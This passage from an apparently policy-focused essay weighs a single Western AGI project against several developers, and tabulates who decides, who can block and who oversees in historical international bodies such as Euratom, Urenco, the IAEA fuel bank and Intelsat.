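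More recent arguments also concern who may build the most advanced AI systems. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that merging the Western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but calls this conclusion very uncertain. *AI centralization and the One Ring* makes a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, but accepts that separate developers may find it harder to keep safety standards high. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A would spread power across more companies and countries.

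These positions are easier to reconcile if one body sets limits on the most dangerous work and several developers continue to work below those limits. Some rivals could then still expose mistakes, but the arrangement would give up the monopoly's simple rule that any other laboratory is a violation.

### Votes, vetoes and oversight compared

Tardieu, the 1946 consultants and the MAGIC proposal all called for very broad monopolies but left the voting rules for later, although a country giving up a technology would most want to know those rules. MacAskill's draft does set voting rules. The bodies that governments have created have clearer rules but reserve much less for themselves.

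| Case | Who decides | Who can block | Who oversees the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tardieu plan, 1932 | Left for later | Left for later | The League, with an assembly of member states for the airlines |
| Atomic Development Authority, 1946 | Left open by the consultants | Baruch would have ended the veto on punishment | A UN organ, perhaps the Security Council |
| Euratom | The Commission, with ministers voting on larger questions | Any member, on research programmes | The Court of Justice |
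| Urenco | Three governments, unanimously, on technology | Each government | The governments' joint committee |
| IAEA fuel bank | The director general, on each request | The board has no vote on individual requests | The IAEA's board |
| Smallpox laboratories | WHO's members, on keeping the virus | The United States and Russia can ignore the result | WHO inspectors |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Members, by cost share | COMSAT | A committee of members |
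| Intelsat, from 1973 | A board with weighted votes | No single member | An Assembly with one vote per country |
| MAGIC | Not specified | Not specified | MAGIC would set its own training limits |
| CIGI's joint laboratory | A political council | The council or the standards agency | Separate bodies for risk, standards and disputes |
| MacAskill's AGI project | Members, by equity | The United States, or any founder with a kill switch | Member governments |
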